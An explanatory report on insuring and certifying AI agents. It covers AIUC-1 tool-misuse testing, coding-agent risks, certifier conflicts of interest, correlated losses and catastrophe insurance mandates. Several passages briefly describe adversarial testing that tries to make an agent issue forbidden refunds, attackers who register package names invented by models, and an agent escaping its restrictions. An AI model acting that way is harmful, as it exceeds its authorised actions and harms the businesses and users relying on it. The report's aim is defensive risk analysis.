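Requirement D003 is meant to stop an agent from misusing its tools, the functions through which it acts on other systems. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* (2026), a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, illustrates it with an unauthorized refund. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds would go through roughly these steps:

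1. The airline limits the agent to approved tools, checks each request before the agent carries it out, caps the number and value of transactions, and logs every action.
2. An auditor examines the settings, the limits and the logs.
3. A tester tries to make the agent issue a forbidden refund, open restricted data or take a decision outside its job. A related requirement, D004, calls for such tests at least every three months.
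4. The airline fixes what failed, and the tester tries again. The report records the results and the remaining risks.
5. AIUC reviews the material and decides whether to issue a certificate, which can give the airline access to insurance.

The caps are probably the most useful part for an insurer, which would otherwise have to guess how much an attacker could take. If the agent can issue refunds of up to C$500 and no more than 20 an hour, an attacker who controls it completely can take at most C$10,000 an hour. If staff notice after three hours, the airline loses at most C$30,000.

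But the requirement itself does not specify how low the caps must be or what share of attacks an agent must resist. Human approval for sensitive actions is optional, as is requirement C009, which covers ways for users to pause or stop a system. AIUC also does not publish how much a failed refund test adds to a premium.

An agent can also change between quarterly tests. If the airline replaces the underlying model the day after a test, the new version could run for almost three months before AIUC tests it. However, AIUC-1 requires the airline to test major changes itself and have a named person approve them. In its submission, AIUC also recommends that financial institutions reassess the affected controls whenever the underlying model, its tools or its permissions change.

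### Rules for coding agents

Two requirements in the July release matter especially for agents that write software. One of them, A008, covers passwords, access keys and other secrets. Its controls include scanning what users paste in, keeping secrets out of generated code, and storing credentials in a dedicated system. Without these controls, a coding agent could copy a private key into a file that its user later publishes.

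B010 covers the security of the code itself. Under it, companies should steer agents toward database queries that resist common attacks and toward established login systems instead of improvised ones. B010 also covers invented package names, a problem that language models made much worse. A model may recommend a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code. One suggested safeguard is to check that a package exists before adding it, but this does not stop an agent from installing a package that an attacker has already created under the invented name.

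These requirements have no dedicated outside test like the one for tool use. If a company puts insecure code on its own list of high-risk outputs, another requirement, C012, calls for quarterly testing by outside experts. That leaves the company a lot of discretion, given how much damage a coding agent can do.

### The ElevenLabs policy

In February 2026, ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced insurance for its voice agents on the basis of an AIUC-1 certificate. The agents had gone through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. ElevenLabs called the policy "first-of-its-kind", but Munich Re had insured a large language model in 2019, and Armilla's liability policy already covered chatbots. ElevenLabs was more plausibly the first company to use an AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents.

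The announcement gives the number of tests but not how many the agents failed. Even if 5,835 randomly chosen conversations produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,900, at 95 percent confidence. ElevenLabs says its platform powers more than three million agents. If each had one conversation a day, that rate would mean about 1,500 failures a day. The real number could be much lower, because the tests were deliberately hostile, or higher, if they missed a common problem.

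ElevenLabs does not disclose the insurers, the coverage limit or the price. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) names Beazley, a specialist insurer, as one of AIUC's partners, but Mindgard is a security vendor citing media reports, and it does not connect Beazley to this policy. So it is unclear who would pay if an ElevenLabs agent caused a large loss. Knowing the insurers would also show which companies had found AIUC's tests good enough to risk their own money.

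ElevenLabs is also one of the companies that help write AIUC-1. According to Mindgard, the January 2026 revision added many controls for voice agents, and ElevenLabs announced its insurance the following month. ElevenLabs had a commercial interest in rules it could meet, though industry experts often help write technical standards, and few people know more about voice agents than those who build them. The company now advertises that agents built on its platform start up to 75 percent of the way to certification. One customer, the Italian property site Immobiliare.it, certified its agent in four weeks and spent less than two hours of engineering time setting up the tests. This may be because the platform already met many of the requirements, or because certification requires little work.

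### Who decides whether an agent passes

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

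External auditors provide some independence. Schellman was the first firm that AIUC accredited, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. The auditors examine code, settings and logs. However, the customer chooses the auditor, so one with a reputation for being difficult may lose business. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says in its submission that it makes that decision itself after reviewing the evidence. Sensiba likewise describes sending its report to AIUC, which then issues the certificate.

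AIUC issues the certificates and presumably is also the one that can withdraw them. Each certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests every quarter, but Mindgard found no published procedure for handling an agent that fails a test. Without clear rules, AIUC could give a valuable customer more time to fix the problem than a small one. An insurer would also want to know whether its cover continues in the meantime.

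Zeltser is also concerned that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so a company can decide which of its agents to certify, and with which tools and data. An airline could certify a chatbot that only answers questions and leave its refund agent untested. A buyer who saw the badge on the airline's website might not realize that the certification didn't cover the refund agent.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. This is reasonable, but the strength of the argument depends on how much AIUC would lose. According to Mindgard, AIUC acts for a licensed insurer and earns commission, possibly with a bonus when losses are low. Suppose it charges $60,000 for certification and earns a 15 percent commission on a $100,000 premium. A customer who passes and buys the policy would then bring in $75,000. If that customer's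 agent later caused a $10 million loss, the insurer, not AIUC, would pay. AIUC might lose its bonus, future commissions and eventually the insurer's support.

The main check on AIUC's testing has to come from the insurers behind it, who can inspect the tests, demand stricter ones or stop providing capacity. Armilla's arrangement is similar, because it assesses AI systems while Lloyd's syndicates bear the losses. Tom Graham of Chaucer told the Financial Times that his group would refuse to cover systems it judged too prone to breakdown. Such a refusal carries more weight than a certifier's promise to be strict, if the insurer understands the tests well enough to dispute the results.

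In its submission, AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says certificates should never replace a financial institution's own judgment. It also warns that reliance on a few assurance providers can become "a source of correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC too, because if its tests missed one type of attack, every agent it certified could have the same weakness.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in launching an assurance for AI agents, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a widely used review of a company's data controls under AICPA rules, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). This gives AIUC-1 a more established partner with long experience of setting rules for auditors. But SOC 2 customers also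 choose and pay their auditors, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" reports have damaged SOC 2's credibility.

### Does certification reduce losses?

There is no public evidence yet that certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones. The tests probably lead companies to fix some faults, and a transaction cap can prevent a loss whether or not the company buys insurance. These are good reasons to expect some benefit, but they don't show how large it is or whether it outweighs any carelessness the insurance encourages.

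A convincing comparison of certified and uncertified agents would need many policies. If 1 percent of uncertified agents cause a claim each year and certification halves that rate, researchers would need to follow about 4,700 agents in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek certification. AIUC and its insurers could begin by publishing how many certified agents they cover, how many claims those agents have caused, and how often agents fail the quarterly tests.

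Rare, large losses would be even harder to study, and some have little to do with how an agent behaves. S&P Global cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in 2025 with authors whose books it had pirated. A $50 million policy would have paid about 3 percent of that sum, if it covered the claim at all. The dispute was about how Anthropic had obtained the books, which testing a finished agent with thousands of hostile prompts would not have revealed.

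## Catastrophic AI losses: lessons from cyber insurance, limits of private cover and proposed mandates

Cyber insurance is the closest test so far of whether insurers can make a fast-changing technology safer. It developed after a 2002 California law required companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. Customers sued, and companies bought insurance against the lawsuits. By October 2012, when the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts to discuss expanding the market, the government hoped insurance would also improve security. Insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, offer discounts for using them and update their requirements every year, faster than any regulator could.

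That mostly did not happen, according to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). Schwarcz also co-wrote the skeptical 2022 article with Kenneth Abraham, and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.

### What cyber insurers asked for

Insurers sent applicants long questionnaires asking whether they encrypted their data, patched their software and used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication and still have overlooked some old accounts that lacked it. Insurers relied mainly on the answers and seldom ran the technical tests that would have found those accounts.

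Most insurers then set the premium by revenue and industry. Suppose a retailer spends $200,000 a year on better security and cuts its expected insured losses by $300,000. If the premium depends only on the retailer's revenue and industry, the insurer keeps the $300,000. The retailer gains only from preventing losses its policy would not have covered.

In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Insurers knew too little about this risk to predict the jump in claims in 2019 and 2020, and premiums rose steeply. According to the news site Semafor, insurers responded to cyber losses in general by raising premiums, narrowing cover and making more use of data-driven risk models.

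The best evidence that insurers also improved security is the spread of multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard. Trout and colleagues agree that insurers eventually made it a minimum requirement, but think that earlier pressure might have reduced the surge in ransomware. Ransomware gave companies a good reason to adopt it even without insurers, so a fair test would compare break-ins at insured and uninsured companies.

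Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurance pays for only 28 percent of an insured company's losses in an average breach.

### Could AI insurers do better?

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the record of cyber insurers. Companies have strong reasons to hide AI failures, so insurers see few of them, and past failures may not predict future ones. Testing an AI system is at least as hard as testing a computer network, and an insurer that pays for thorough tests may lose customers to a cheaper one that doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for narrow performance guarantees like Munich Re's. For AI safety in general, they want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests before anyone is harmed.

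Trout and colleagues, who include employees of AIUC, insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, blame competition for much of cyber insurance's poor record. Each insurer kept its claims data private in the hope of pricing better than its rivals, and major insurers began pooling data only in 2021. For AI, they propose testing systems before a loss and using the results in place of the missing claims history. They also want insurers to share incident data. That should be easier than in cyber insurance, because a chatbot's hallucination rate doesn't help attackers or reveal personal details. The data also becomes outdated within months, so insurers have less to gain by keeping it private.

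Supporters of insurance as private governance find their best precedent in anesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled confidential claims files to find out what was killing patients. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices paid 15 to 25 percent less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment must have helped too. Anesthesia changed slowly enough for old claims to remain useful, but insurers may learn little about a 2027 AI model from claims involving a 2025 one.

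Technical testing addresses the complaint about questionnaires, and AIUC and Munich Re already do it, but the incentive problem is harder to solve. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident reports because plaintiffs could obtain them and use them against the policyholder. Trout and colleagues concede that insurers left to themselves will probably compete as they did in cyber, and they ask governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. Both groups therefore want mandatory reporting, though they disagree about how much insurers would add to it.

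### Why shared failures defeat pooling

An insurer stays solvent by selling many policies whose losses do not coincide. Take 100 policies, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a €10 million loss. The expected total is €10 million a year, whether or not the losses are connected. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, depends heavily on the connection:

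- If the policies fail independently, it is €10 million × √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about €10 million.
- If they all fail together, it is €1,000 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about €100 million.

If failures are independent, the insurer faces more than five claims in fewer than one year in 1,000, so €50 million nearly always covers the year's claims. If all the policies fail together, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €1 billion in the other. The insurer then needs 20 times as much money to back the same policies, and investors will expect a return on that money.

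Selling more policies doesn't protect an insurer against policies that all fail together. The standard deviation of losses is ten times the expected loss whether the insurer sells 100 such policies or 10,000. If the 10,000 policies were independent, it would be a tenth of the expected loss.

AI is close to the second case because three providers of foundation models account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose three models each have 27 of the insurer's 100 customers, and the other 19 use unrelated systems. If a failure in one model hits all 27 of its users, the standard deviation of the insurer's annual payouts is about €47 million. In about 3 percent of years, the insurer would owe at least €270 million. Insurers usually spread their customers across regions and industries, but that helps little when a bank in Toronto and a hospital in Munich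 run the same model.

Real failures would be less uniform, since a defect that ruins one chatbot may not affect another with different safeguards. Still, Trout and colleagues cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty update crashed computers around the world. They estimate the US losses at tens of billions of dollars.

For now, they advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures of an upstream model provider. The exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the loss with a customer who cannot inspect or repair the model. It could also cause disputes, because without good logs nobody can tell whether the model or the customer's software was at fault.

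### Where private cover runs out

Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS. Trout and colleagues think large companies could assemble billions of dollars in cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate, and that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions. They expect almost no private cover above about $50 billion. For comparison, they estimate US losses from the September 11, 2001 attacks at roughly $150 billion and from COVID-19 at $20 trillion.

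AI risk is also hard to price because the technology changes quickly. By one estimate, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, while most insurers review a policy once a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An insurer that had covered Anthropic's liabilities in January would have set its price without knowing about those capabilities.

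Criminals are another problem because an insurer can demand safeguards from its customer but has no contract with the person who tricks the customer's model into writing malicious code. Trout and colleagues say that insurance cannot replace law enforcement. Many cyber insurers already exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure, and Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers will probably make similar exclusions. Those exclusions would leave out some of the disasters that worry AI researchers most.

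No payout can compensate for human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring smaller accidents could still reduce that risk. An insurer that pays whenever an AI agent escapes its restrictions and damages a network has a reason to demand stronger restrictions. Those might also help against a much more capable agent, but only if the small and large failures have similar causes.

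### What frontier developers hold

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have little insurance compared with what they might owe. OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by Dey (2025), though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was significantly lower. Even $300 million would pay only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

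Kevin Kalinich of Aon, a broker OpenAI has used, said insurers lacked capacity to cover model providers. In remarks carried by Asianet Newsable, he said they could not afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". OpenAI had discussed setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurer owned by the business it insures.

Anthropic similarly warned in its October 2026 prospectus, filed before it went public, that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). The company also warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

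Lawyers fill a prospectus with every risk they can think of, so the filing's warning of a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is likely. Its financial disclosures are more informative. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion settlement and that Anthropic has given some indemnities without a cap. If one flaw in a model triggered many of these indemnities, Anthropic would owe them all at once.

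### Making insurance compulsory

A company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1 percent risk of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $200 million. It would not spend $500 million to remove the risk, even though doing so would spare the public $1 billion in expected harm.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes compulsory insurance to cover losses that exceed a developer's assets. If the developer had to buy $100 billion of cover, an accurate premium would be at least $1 billion a year, and spending $500 million on safety would be a bargain. But private insurers would not sell that much cover, so the requirement would act as a ban unless the industry or the government supplied the rest.

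Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, leaving the company with no financial reason to avoid causing more harm. The essay turns to punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. Suppose an accident did $10 million of damage but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion. A court might add $100 million for the disaster that the developer risked, but it would need to know that probability, which would be hard to establish.

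Trout is less concerned that developers will lack the assets to pay for the harm they cause, because the largest can cover all but the most extreme accidents. Anthropic, for example, had raised $32 billion by late 2025, according to Semafor, so it could pay a $1.5 billion settlement.

Competition weakens developers' incentive to invest in safety. A developer pays for safety research immediately, while its rivals can copy much of the benefit. If a project costs $100 million and saves each of three developers $50 million in expected losses, none of them will fund it alone, although together they would gain $50 million. Developers also fear losing the market to a faster rival. And if one developer causes an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, the whole industry's reputation suffers, so the careless developer bears only part of the harm.

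Trout therefore proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few large developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through one specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual could fund the $100 million project because all three owners would benefit, and it could not lose customers to a laxer insurer. Trout would bar pure captives, such as the one OpenAI discussed, because a developer that insures itself gets no outside scrutiny. He prefers the narrow mandate to a broad requirement with low coverage limits, which would mostly cover accidents that courts and customers already punish.

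The law would also hold developers liable without proof of fault, or make them the only party liable, so that the mutual would know which losses it had to prevent. Trout's employer, AIUC, could profit if AI insurance became mandatory, although a monopoly mutual might leave AIUC little of that business.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has an example of such layers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a nuclear operator buys private liability insurance, now about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator contributes, up to about $158 million per reactor. After a $2 billion accident in a country with 100 reactors, the private insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would pay the remaining $1.5 billion, or $15 million per reactor. The law caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, roughly $16 billion, and commits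 Congress to consider what to do about any further damage. Before the operators' pool existed, the government promised up to $500 million above the private cover.

The pool gives operators a financial reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares incident data. A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, insures the operators' own losses and gives discounts for good performance. Serious incidents became much rarer, and Trout and colleagues credit this system with improving safety.

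AI developers may not respond to insurance as nuclear operators did. A meltdown destroys a reactor worth billions, but a developer still has its model after someone uses it to help attack a power grid. Most US utilities in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. A federal regulator also inspected the same plants, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from insurance.

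CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar federal backstop for AI that would take effect in stages. The case for preparing early rests on the aftermath of September 11, when insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover, holding up major construction projects and grounding airlines until the government stepped in. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years if insurers and investors withdrew in the same way. Their estimate describes a scenario and is not a forecast.

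A backstop creates moral hazard of its own. If taxpayers cover everything above $50 billion for free, developers and insurers have no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $50 billion one, because either would cost them $50 billion. Making the industry pay a large amount first, as the nuclear system does, reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

### Pricing, lobbying and public regulation

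Nuclear insurers did surprisingly well at pricing a disaster that had never happened, which critics doubt anyone can do. They estimated one serious incident in every 400 reactor-years, while a contemporary government report estimated one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, the insurers' rate means an incident every four years, and the government's means one every 200 years. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found the insurers' figure to be roughly right. But a reactor runs for decades with few changes, while an AI developer may replace its best model several times a year, so a mutual might only be able to rank developers by risk. That would still let it charge careless developers more.

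Insurance companies also lobby, which can help the public because insurers gain from rules that reduce claims. US car insurers, for example, campaigned for mandatory airbags. A mutual owned by AI developers would want its members to have fewer accidents, but it would also gain from a lower cap on what they owe victims.

Schwarcz and Wolff worry most that governments will wait for insurers to act. Ten years passed between the 2012 meeting on cyber insurance and the federal law that required critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents. An insurance mandate need not cause such a delay, since nuclear operators have had both compulsory insurance and strict regulation for decades. Legislators could require incident reports first, which would also provide data that a future mutual insurer could use to set prices.

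An insurance mandate also depends on liability law. In its comments on a California policy report, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims cannot win in court, a liability insurer has nothing to pay and no reason to demand safeguards. Recent law has moved away from liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. California's S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards but drops the liability focus of an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

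No jurisdiction appears to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophic harm. China has announced measures to make AI insurance for businesses more available and affordable, according to CSIS, but their purpose is to speed up adoption.
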